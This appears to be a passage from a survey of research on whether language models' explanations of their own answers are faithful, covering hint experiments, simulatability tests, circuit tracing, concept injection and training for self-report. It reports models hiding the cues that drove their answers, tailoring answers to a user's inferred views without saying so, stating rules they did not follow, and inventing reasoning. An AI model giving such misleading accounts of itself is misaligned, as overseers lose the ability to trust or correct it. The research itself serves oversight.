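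Zhou and colleagues compared such statements with a rule that needs no access to the model at all, which is to credit the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion. This scored between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely arrive at one particular wrong answer unless somebody has suggested it. The rule is useless for the cases people would most like to separate, where the answer matches the suggestion but the model might have given it anyway. Still, a bystander with the rule would often have done better than the frontier models did by reporting on themselves. (Training can improve the reports considerably.)

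In these tests of frontier models, the user openly suggested an answer. An AI agent also reads emails, files and notes through tools, and may pick up a preference from them that nobody has stated. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's politics appeared either in a plain summary or in raw material such as Slack messages. The same text reached the model either in the user's message or as tool output.

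The researchers looked at answers that took the user's side and measured how often the chain of thought recorded the decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this happened less often when the text came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference than when it was stated. The gap between user message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The researchers did not establish that the cue caused each answer, but they kept only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without a cue.

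### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these experiments count an explanation as false if it omits the hint. A model's computation involves a huge number of operations, and a paragraph has to leave most of them out. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete but contain nothing false.

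Zaman and Srivastava offer two kinds of evidence. In one experiment, they sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one out of $k$ would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for one small model at $k = 16$, but stayed below 50% for two others. They see the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but the chance of at least one success always rises with more attempts. A model that mentioned the professor at random one time in eight would reach 88% in sixteen attempts, yet someone who read a single explanation would usually not learn about the professor. Extra attempts hardly helped the smaller models when the hint was a data tag or a visual mark. This result is more informative because it suggests that these models leave out some kinds of cue almost every time.

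The other experiment is stronger. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability that a model gives the hinted answer after reading question $x$ and chain of thought $c$. The researchers kept the question free of hints and swapped in $c_h$, a chain of thought that the model had written under the influence of a hint but that did not mention it:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{average of } \big[\, p(x, c_h) - p(x, c) \,\big]$$

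With the professor hint, the effect that passed through the reasoning text was above zero for all the small models and tasks, so the text was helping to produce the answer. With the data tag, which gives the answer away, most of the effect generally did not pass through the text, and the reasoning looked more like a justification after the fact.

A chain of thought can therefore be a real step between the hint and the answer. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument about boiling points, and the argument leads it to choose C. The argument is then part of what caused the answer, much as a shopper may really have found the last pair of stockings softer because it came last. But someone who asks what triggered the answer and is told only about boiling points will not think of removing the professor's opinion. An acknowledgement rate measures how often models report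 that kind of trigger, not how much of the remaining explanation is true.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

Hint experiments also work only when models follow the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore hints fairly reliably, and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhou and colleagues show that users' suggestions can still change newer models' answers, but as models follow hints less often, these experiments cover less of their behaviour.

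In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the same group proposed a test that doesn't use planted hints. If an explanation shows how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

Their example involves two heart patients whose records differ only in age. Suppose the model predicts heart disease for the first man, who is 64, but not for the second, who is 43, so age must have made the difference. An observer sees the first man's record and the model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answer for the second man. If the explanation says that such chest pain is worrying at the first man's age, she will correctly expect a different answer for the younger man. If it mentions only the chest pain, she will wrongly expect the same answer.

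The researchers have an observer make such predictions with and without the explanations, and calculate the *normalised simulatability gain*:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of predictions that are right. As an invented example, suppose the observer gets 14 of 20 predictions right without explanations and 16 right with them. The gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of her errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made her predictions worse. If she had started with 18 right, one more correct prediction would have given a gain of 0.5, so the measure is unstable when the behaviour is easy to predict.

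Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees' resignations, incomes and the results of a bank's marketing, and to choose between victims in moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features. Five language models, four of them among the 18, acted as observers.

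Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a small Gemma model. For GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 34.7%. In a comparison of only the Qwen models, the short explanations written for users helped more than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

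The size of the gain also depends on the observer. Without an explanation, the observers often expected the answer to change when it did not. One of them made this mistake in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut that to 18%. Mayne and colleagues count this as a real benefit, but any confident paragraph supporting the first answer might have had the same effect, whoever wrote it.

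### Explanations written by another model

To test that, they replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more in every family. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. For the Gemma models, it was 35.0% with their own and 33.2% with the substitutes.

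In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's cited her low salary, junior post, age and education. In the comparison case, the employee had more education and had been there longer, and GPT-5.2's answer changed. All five observers predicted this change when given GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did when given Claude's.

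Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access, but the advantage is small. Across the five families, the substitute explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the observers was not specific to the model that made the decision.

The comparison also gave the outsider little to work with. The substitute was another model's explanation of its own decision, and that model had not been shown a few hundred of GPT-5.2's other decisions and asked to work out the pattern. Song and colleagues' standard requires a comparison with an observer who has the same behavioural data, and such an observer might do as well as the model or better. Mayne and colleagues also acknowledge that models may have learned some facts about themselves in training, which they could report without inspecting the decision in question.

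Good predictions also don't show which mechanism produced the behaviour. The model that assessed the two heart patients may have given age a separate weight, or it may have compared each whole record with typical patients from its training data. The explanation "His age makes this worrying" would predict the second answer equally well in either case. Mayne and colleagues compare self-explanations to LIME and SHAP, two tools that fit a simple formula to a complicated model's behaviour on inputs similar to a given one. Such a formula can be accurate for those inputs without resembling the model's actual computation.

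### Explanations that misled every observer

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Mayne and colleagues first called this egregious unfaithfulness and now call such explanations "highly misleading".

In the clearest example, one of the moral dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers exchanged the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in the same way. GPT-5.2 had given a rule that it did not follow, and had not mentioned the victims' sex, the one difference that changed its choice.

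The average gain on the moral dilemmas was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes data. One of the Gemma models had a gain of −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have done better to ignore its explanations. In the income data, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes in race, sex or age did not, so the misleading explanations did not seem to conceal prejudice in general.

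The term "highly misleading" may be too strong for some of these cases. The definition requires all five observers to be wrong after reading the explanation, but it doesn't require any of them to have been right beforehand. Some pairs may be hard to predict regardless of the explanation, and if a model answers the same question differently on different occasions, all five observers will sometimes be wrong. The rate at which all five were wrong without explanations would help to distinguish these cases from ones where the explanation misled them.

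### Naming the smallest change

Researchers can ask the model itself what would have changed its decision, instead of leaving the prediction to an observer. In Mayne's example from *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, a model judges a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk.

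Suppose the answer would change at 110. If the model gives 80, its claim is *valid*, because changing the record to 80 does change the answer, but it doesn't help much in locating the limit. If the model gives 130, the change is suitably small but the claim is false. A clinician who believed it might prescribe a drug to lower the man's blood pressure slightly, and the model would still rate him as high risk.

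Mayne's team first collected a model's prediction for every record in each of three datasets, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked seven models for changes to a record that would reverse their decisions. Nearly all the proposed changes did so, but they were often much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually suggested one that was too small to work. The models' chains of thought contained no attempt to predict how they would answer the altered question, and telling them to make that prediction made almost no difference.

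This is compatible with the positive results on prediction. The explanation "His blood pressure is high" can help an observer who would otherwise have to guess what mattered, even if the model has no accurate information about the blood pressure at which its answer would change.

### From known causes to unknown ones

All these experiments depend on a cause or a comparison that researchers can control. Using their results to judge a self-explanation when nobody knows the cause means assuming that the new case resembles the experiments in whatever makes the model's reports right or wrong. If it does, the explanation should be right about as often as the model's reports of planted causes were.

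The results above give several reasons to doubt that planted causes resemble unplanned ones. Models disclosed the influence of the same words at very different rates depending on whether the words came from a user or a tool. DeepSeek-R1 reported most harmful hints and almost no helpful ones. An unplanned cause could differ from all of these planted cues. A person could name every text cue in a sentence, whereas a habit left over from training may not correspond to any familiar concept. Mayne and colleagues also leave open whether results from settings where models have no incentive to mislead apply in settings where they have one.

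Even a stable rate of accuracy would not be enough, because the value of a report depends on how common the cause is. Take GPT-5.5's figures, with which it credited 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others. If half of all suggestions were influential, a statement that credited the user would be right about 71% of the time:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.55}{0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.5 \times 0.23} \approx 0.71$$

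If only one suggestion in twenty were influential, the same calculation would give 11%. Researchers can count the influential cases in an experiment, but nobody knows how many there are in ordinary use.

Real behaviour also often has several causes. Suppose an agent has read ten documents, two of which contain the same false claim, and repeats the claim in its report. Removing either document changes nothing because the other remains, so removing one at a time would make it seem that neither was influential. Testing every combination of ten documents would take 1,024 runs, or several times that if the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Zhou and colleagues supply a single piece of information in their main experiments and up to three in further tests.

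The inference would be easier to justify if reports stayed accurate for kinds of cause that researchers had held back, and for cues in places where the model had not encountered them before. Sampling real incidents would help even more. A company might pick 30 of the last 100 odd actions by its agents at random, investigate each as thoroughly as needed to find its cause, and only then compare the causes with what the agents said. If the investigators found all 30 causes, they would have a fair estimate of how accurate the agents' reports were for the other 70.

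They would probably solve fewer, perhaps 18, mostly incidents that they could rerun or that had a simple cause. The agents' accuracy on these 18 would be weak evidence of their accuracy on the other 12. For those 12, an explanation can still suggest something to change in the next experiment, if there is some way to run one.

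## Experiments that compare a model's report with its internal computation

A hint experiment can show that a model failed to mention what triggered its answer, but it reveals little about how the model produced that answer. To check what a model reports about its own computation, researchers need a separate record of that computation. Some have traced how a model reached an answer, and others have altered its activations, so that they know what a correct report would mention.

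### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They then traced which of its internal features had increased or decreased the activity of others in producing that answer, and found two parallel pathways.

One route estimated the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other route dealt only with the last digits. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated features for results ending in 5. If the estimate means "somewhere from 88 to 97", the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

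When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The tracing had found no carrying step. The model correctly reported combining the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5, but it left out the estimate and described carrying a 1 instead.

The researchers also tested the last-digit feature by changing it. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, which the model could do by adding the volume number, 36, to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

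The model probably learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying, separately from learning to add. The explanation is an excellent justification of the answer, since anyone can use it to check that 95 is correct.

The researchers also used these tools to show a model working backwards from a suggested answer in its chain of thought. They asked it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and mentioned that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. It wrote down a value of about 0.8 as if it had calculated it, but the tracing showed that it had divided the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved it away from 0.8. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the tracing showed that it did take the square root of 64, and a false suggestion from the user didn't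 change the result. So the model's written reasoning can match its computation, but a reader who saw only the text would have had trouble telling the two cases apart.

### Planting a concept in the activations

Tracing is slow, and researchers have to interpret what they find. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* avoids some of these problems by putting a known state into the model and asking the model about it, a method he calls *concept injection*.

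To get an activation pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it began to answer. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average, which removes whatever the prompts have in common:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \text{average of } a_w \text{ over other words } w$$

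He then started a new conversation, which told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials but not on others. From just before the trial began until the end of the model's answer, he added the pattern to the activations $h$ at that layer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha \, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The model had to report whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

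A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting an injected concept before mentioning that concept, and named it correctly. The order matters because an injected pattern tends to make a model talk about the concept. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes an earlier demonstration in which a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge made a model mention the bridge constantly. That model seemed to notice the repeated mentions only after reading its own output, which any other reader could also have done.

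Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. If the injection was too weak, the model didn't detect it, and if it was too strong, the output became incoherent or the model described the concept as physically present. In one failure, the model reported a tiny speck after the pattern for "dust" was injected. It succeeded most often with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

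In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes had many false alarms.

An injection might push a model toward answering yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while the model answered unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and the share of yes answers did not rise. The model might also claim a detection because doing so lets it mention the injected concept. To test this, Lindsey changed the instructions so that a model that detected nothing would talk about a concept of its choice, which gave it another way to mention the injected one. The detection rate was 18% in 50 trials, almost the same as before.

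The result depended more on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. An employee who asks the office robot why it stopped can't tell it what to look for, because she doesn't know what kind of internal state to ask about.

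### Detecting a change without knowing its content

Other groups have since tried the experiment on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, extensively reproduced the detection result in large models of this kind. They found that the models could detect that something was odd even when they could not reliably identify the injected concept.

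Some of Lindsey's own results support the same conclusion. Injecting the reverse of a concept pattern, which has no obvious meaning, produced detections about as often as injecting the pattern itself. In those reversed cases, the model claimed to notice "mirror", "water" or "Pennsylvania", with no discernible system. Lindsey suspects that the model made up these answers, though it may really have detected an injection.

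The injection continued while the model was answering, and injecting "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely. Even in a successful trial, the model could therefore have detected a disturbance without recognising its content, begun a sentence about it, and ended with "bread" because the injection favoured that word. The rule about order establishes that the detection did not come from reading the output, but not that the model recognised what it had detected before naming it.

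The ability to detect injections seems to come from the later stages of training. Lindsey tested some *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They often reported injections that had not happened, and none scored above zero once he subtracted the false alarms. Macar, summarizing newer work on open models that Lindsey helped to supervise, reports that the ability was absent in base models and strongest when the model answered as its trained assistant character. It emerged during training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones, and there were no false alarms across several wordings of the question.

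That training could have given the model a way to detect disturbances, or taught it when to report one. A base model continues a text, and in many stories a character who is asked about strange thoughts has some, so the model may report them even when there is no disturbance. If an assistant normally denies having such thoughts, researchers can more easily notice when it detects one. Lindsey found that some older models did better in versions trained not to refuse, which also suggests that part of the difference lies in what a model is disposed to say.

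### Telling an injection from an instruction

In Lindsey's main experiment, every trial was either normal or injected, so a model that could recognise only that something was unusual would have detected injections as well as one that could recognise a change to its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tried to separate these abilities by adding a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". They left the activations unchanged and added an instruction to the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X", along with a statement that everything the model wanted to say related to X.

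Singh and colleagues first gave open models Lindsey's two options, an injected thought or no intervention. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced his pattern of very few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections, but both classified many gaslight trials as injections. The researchers then added a third option, manipulation of the text, and randomised the order. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and picked "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen-3-32B strongly preferred "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and also failed with three. When the researchers reran the best settings with 250 samples per concept, detection rates varied a lot between concepts.

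They conclude that the reports are compatible with a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell the two interventions apart.

The first half of this experiment is a slightly unfair test. A model told that it is obsessed with elephants probably does have unusual elephant-related activations, and with only two options, "injected thought" is an understandable answer. The three-option test is fairer, but its result is odd, because anyone who read the gaslight instruction in the prompt could classify those trials correctly. A model that gets them wrong is failing to use information in the prompt, so the errors may reflect difficulty with the task as well as a lack of access to its own states.

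Lindsey had tested a related possibility, that models mistake an injected concept for something they have read. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks. This shows that a model can still repeat the text correctly when a concept is injected, but the experiment did not ask the model to decide which kind of manipulation had taken place.

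Singh and colleagues want more than correct detection. They ask whether the model represents its own state as a state, and they illustrate the difference with a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain quantity exceeds a threshold. The program could be very accurate without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. It might be good enough as an alarm, but it would explain almost nothing about behaviour, because it would print the same sentence for every kind of alteration.

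### Whether a model can beat an outside observer

Concept injection is designed to give the model a chance of privileged access, since the prompt doesn't contain the injected concept. When researchers ask about states that arise in ordinary use, they have to rule out that the model inferred the answer from its input.

Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who used short sentences about right and wrong, such as one about a parent who tells a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you". Li Ji-An and colleagues measured where the model's activations for each sentence fell along some direction, divided the sentences into two groups at a cut-off, and showed the model examples labelled by group. The model then labelled new sentences with accuracy well above chance, so it appeared to have knowledge of its own activations.

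But the groups largely followed the meaning of the sentences, so a model could learn them like any other classification. When Singh and colleagues derived the direction from randomly shuffled labels, which broke the link with meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. For another version of the task, they trained simple classifiers on the words' initial representations, before the network had processed them in context. These classifiers matched or beat the model's accuracy. The random direction is a harsh test, because a person can report being hungry but not the value of an arbitrary combination of nerve signals. The classifier result is harder to dismiss, because the classifiers had no access to the states that the model was supposedly reporting.

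In a second experiment, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models classify how strongly they "believed" a known fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, compared with a prompt's false claim that the capital is Rome. Singh and colleagues again found that a classifier given only two of the names did at least about as well. Llama 3 70B classified the strength of the false claim with 54% accuracy, while the two classifiers reached 55% and 57%.

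*Temperature*, the randomness setting that Comșa and Shanahan used, illustrates why some states are poor candidates for introspection. The network gives each possible next word $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. If there are only two possible words and one scores 2 points higher, its probability is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 2. The software divides by $T$ after the network has computed the scores, so the network's activations at that step are the same at either setting. Information about the temperature reaches the model only through the words the software picks.

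The model that wrote the text might still have an advantage over other readers, because it could compare each word with its own scores and detect that the software kept picking words with low scores. Another model would have to use its own scores in place of the writer's. If models can make this comparison, it made no difference in Song and colleagues' temperature test.

A related study by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald concerns grammar. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, found by multiplying the probabilities of its words in order:

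$$P(\text{sentence}) = p(w_1)\, p(w_2 \mid w_1)\, p(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) \cdots$$

A language model usually assigns a higher probability to "The keys to the cabinet are here" than to the same sentence with "is". Researchers can also ask the model which sentence is grammatical. If it uses its own knowledge to answer, its judgements should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a very similar model. According to the summary in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), a model's judgements did match its own probabilities better, but the similarity between models largely explained the advantage. Two models that have learned nearly the same grammar can describe each other's knowledge about as well as their own.

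Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report some positive evidence in *Me, Myself, and π*. They asked models that had no extra training to predict their own output, such as the fifth word of their answer to a prompt, without first writing the answer out. In another task, a model had to identify which of five similar questions had produced one of its answers. Across all tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

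However, the comparison models had not studied the target's other answers, so the comparison has the same gap as Mayne and colleagues' test with substitute explanations. The tasks also concern what a model will output, and a model could predict its fifth word perfectly without knowing what led to it. Naphade and colleagues left reports about internal mechanisms for later work.

In a task with ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of the choices it would make after long reasoning were more accurate than its quick decisions. Asking for a prediction may have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. When the researchers examined Qwen3-32B on the same task, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis. A broader analysis would improve the prediction without foresight or access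 to a stored plan.

### A change that models contained but did not report

The largest set of tests found no introspection of this kind. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the activations of eight open models while they processed questions from twelve ordinary benchmarks, and asked each model whether its computation had changed. The models had between 0.5 billion and 15 billion weights. Each altered run had a matching sham run with the same questions and no alteration, so a model could not score well by always answering yes.

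The main score is the AUROC, which asks how often the report ranks an altered run above a sham run:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{sham}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{sham}})$$

Here $g$ is the strength of the reported detection. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the score was 0.5007. A statistical equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

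Ferrara also compared the reports with two other controls: a random alteration meant to disturb the output as much as the real one, and a second copy of the model that saw only the text. He matched the disturbance properly for only one model, but this hardly affects the conclusion, since none of the models did better than even the sham runs.

To show that the activations contained evidence of the alterations, he trained a simple classifier on them. It distinguished altered runs from sham runs in 46 of 48 held-out cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 36 of 48 for Mistral-7B. With activations from later layers, it made no mistakes for either model, so the information was still present closer to the output. He then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report the alterations. It answered correctly for all 100 new alterations and all 100 sham runs.

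Ferrara concludes that the model had the information but failed to carry it from its internal state into its report. The classifier supports the first part of this conclusion, but it was trained with the right answers, and the rest of the network may not use the information that a classifier can extract. The fine-tuned copy shows only that training can create a connection between the internal state and the report.

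The total of more than 78,000 measurements also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 11,216 pairs all come from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the test of all eight models yielded just 508 usable pairs. The smallest model almost never gave an answer that the researcher could score. On nearly every trial, Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed, whether or not there had been an alteration. But its stated confidence tended to be lower on altered runs, and ranking the runs by confidence gave an AUROC of 0.647. The alteration therefore had some effect on the model's output that its yes-or-no answers did not show.

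### Why the results differ

Lindsey's best models named an injected concept one time in five, but Ferrara's could not detect an alteration at all. Both results may be right, because the experiments differ in many ways.

Model size is one possible explanation for the different results. Ferrara's largest models had about 15 billion weights, and most of the open models that reproduced Lindsey's detections were much larger. But Lindsey found no strong relationship between capability and success among his other models, so size alone is an incomplete explanation.

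The alterations also differed. Lindsey injected patterns that represented words and kept adding them while the model answered. Ferrara's alterations didn't represent any concept, and in some conditions he stopped them before asking the question. When Lindsey tried random patterns, he had to make them much stronger to get any detections, and even then the model reported only 9 in 100. This result is a good reason to expect fewer reports from Ferrara's models.

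Lindsey also searched for the best layer and strength, while Ferrara's main comparison used one layer. Searching is a reasonable way to test whether a model can ever do something, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model does so in normal use, where nobody adjusts its internal states to make them easy to report.

Finally, a model that has learned to deny having unusual thoughts will score zero no matter how much information it contains. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence ratings suggest this was part of the problem. Researchers could separate several of these possibilities by testing Lindsey's and Ferrara's alterations on the same models, with the same questions and graded answers instead of yes or no.

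### Checking whether a report and a choice share a cause

Injected states don't ordinarily make a model do anything it would need to explain. Atkinson and colleagues instead studied reports about actual choices. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 invented customers, each with hidden preferences about one kind of product. One customer, Gregor Samsa, was buying a washing machine. As in the example of the flats, the value of an option was a weighted sum of features such as price and noise. Each customer had five randomly chosen weights. The training data included the correct choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature, and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

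The model learned to choose long before it could report. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included a report. (Atkinson and colleagues call a model faithful if its reports match its choices. That is a matter of accuracy, and they test separately whether the report depends on the same cause as the choice.)

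For that test, the researchers built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the preferences of the same new customer, but one started from the early version of the model and the other from the late version. Both made good choices, but only the one built on the late version reported the preferences accurately. The new learning was stored in a small set of added weights, so the researchers could estimate how much each part contributed to the choices and, separately, to the reports. They then compared the two lists of contributions on a similarity scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same pattern.

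The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate models, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, the contributions to the reports also peaked at layer 38, but those to the choices peaked at layer 49, which suggests that the preferences were stored too late in the network for the reporting process to use them. An experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, supports this explanation. The model reported its preferences poorly after normal training, but much better when training changed only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

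Because contribution scores are estimates, Atkinson and colleagues also ran an intervention. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount, so their choices and reports drew on many of the same weights.

This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes. The method is also unusually practical, because the similarity score can be calculated without understanding the report. But the two groups' scores overlap, so they can't show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. Some accurate models scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest these might be correct confabulators, which give the right answer through a process unconnected to the choice. In the main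 comparison, every accurate model was also built on the version with more training, so some other effect of longer training could have contributed to the difference.

The experiment used simple preferences with five weights, and the researchers knew the right answers. The reports might also reflect knowledge of Gregor Samsa more than of the model itself, as an assistant who has shopped for a client for years can describe the client's taste.

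### The limits of the internal standard

Checking a model's report against an account of its internal computation assumes that the account is right and reasonably complete. Tracing the cosine answer showed that the model worked backwards from the user's suggestion, but not why it used the suggestion. In another case, where the model seemed to guess, the researchers said they could not rule out computations that their method had missed.

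Researchers have published more than one account of how language models do even simple addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix and seem to add by a kind of rotation. As a rough analogy, you can find the last digit of 36 + 59 on a ten-hour clock by moving the hand forward 9 hours from 6, which brings it to 5. These were different models from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the two accounts might also describe similar processes at different levels of detail. But if a model reported adding by rotation, a grader who knew only about lookup features would mark the report wrong, perhaps unfairly.

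Injecting a pattern into a model's internal activity gives researchers a firmer standard for checking its report, because they know what they added. But Anthropic acknowledges that a pattern labelled "bread" may not represent exactly that concept in the model. Even a correct report of "bread" only identifies an internal state and doesn't explain anything the model did.

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an explanation, and it resembles the studies in which people defended a choice they had not made. He showed a model a sentence about a crooked painting and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the answer "bread" himself. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually apologised and called it an accident. He then repeated the test, adding the pattern for "bread" to the activations before the answer, and the model often accepted the word as its own. Adding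 the pattern after the answer had no similar effect, so the model apparently relied on a record of what it had been about to say.

That is evidence that the model's report depends on an earlier internal state. But in the painting example, Claude Opus 4.1 also explained its answer, claiming it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting. The model had made up the story, and the injected pattern had affected whether it accepted the word.

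## Experiments that train models to explain themselves

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 because people describe addition that way, and ordinary training doesn't compare a model's account of its arithmetic with how it did the sum. Researchers can add this comparison by measuring a fact about the model, asking the model about it, and adjusting the weights toward the right answer. For example, if removing a hint changes a model's answer from A to B, they train the model to say "My answer would change to B" when asked about removing the hint.

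Training a model to explain itself can make its reports more accurate without giving it any privileged access to its own workings. The model might learn from the training examples that it tends to follow hints on chemistry questions, which another model could learn just as well. Researchers usually check for this by training a second model on the same facts about the first and comparing how well each predicts the first model's behaviour.

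### Predicting one's own answers

Felix Binder and colleagues ran this check in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, without first acting them out. An invented example is asking the model whether its reply to a request for a holiday tip would name a place in Europe. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on that behaviour did.

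The result concerns predicting what a model will do, and a model could do that correctly without knowing why it behaves that way. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, note that the model could work out its reply internally and then report only the part requested. Binder's group acknowledged this possibility. Singh and colleagues accept that such self-simulation would meet the requirement for privileged access, but they don't count it as monitoring one's own states.

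*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Binder's group also found no privileged access in a task closer to explanation, where models had to predict the influence of a hint.

### Describing habits that the training examples never named

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour that followed a pattern, such as always taking risks or always avoiding them. The examples never named the pattern. The models could still describe their new tendency with considerable accuracy in new conversations that contained none of the examples.

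Nobody had trained these models to describe themselves, so they can't have copied their answers from a sentence such as "GPT-4o is risk-seeking" in the fine-tuning data. But Plunkett and colleagues point out two possible explanations for the answers. The models may have had some access to the tendency, or training on risky choices may also have made them more likely to call themselves risk-seeking. In the second case, the same training would have produced the tendency and the description separately, and the tendency could later change without the description changing.

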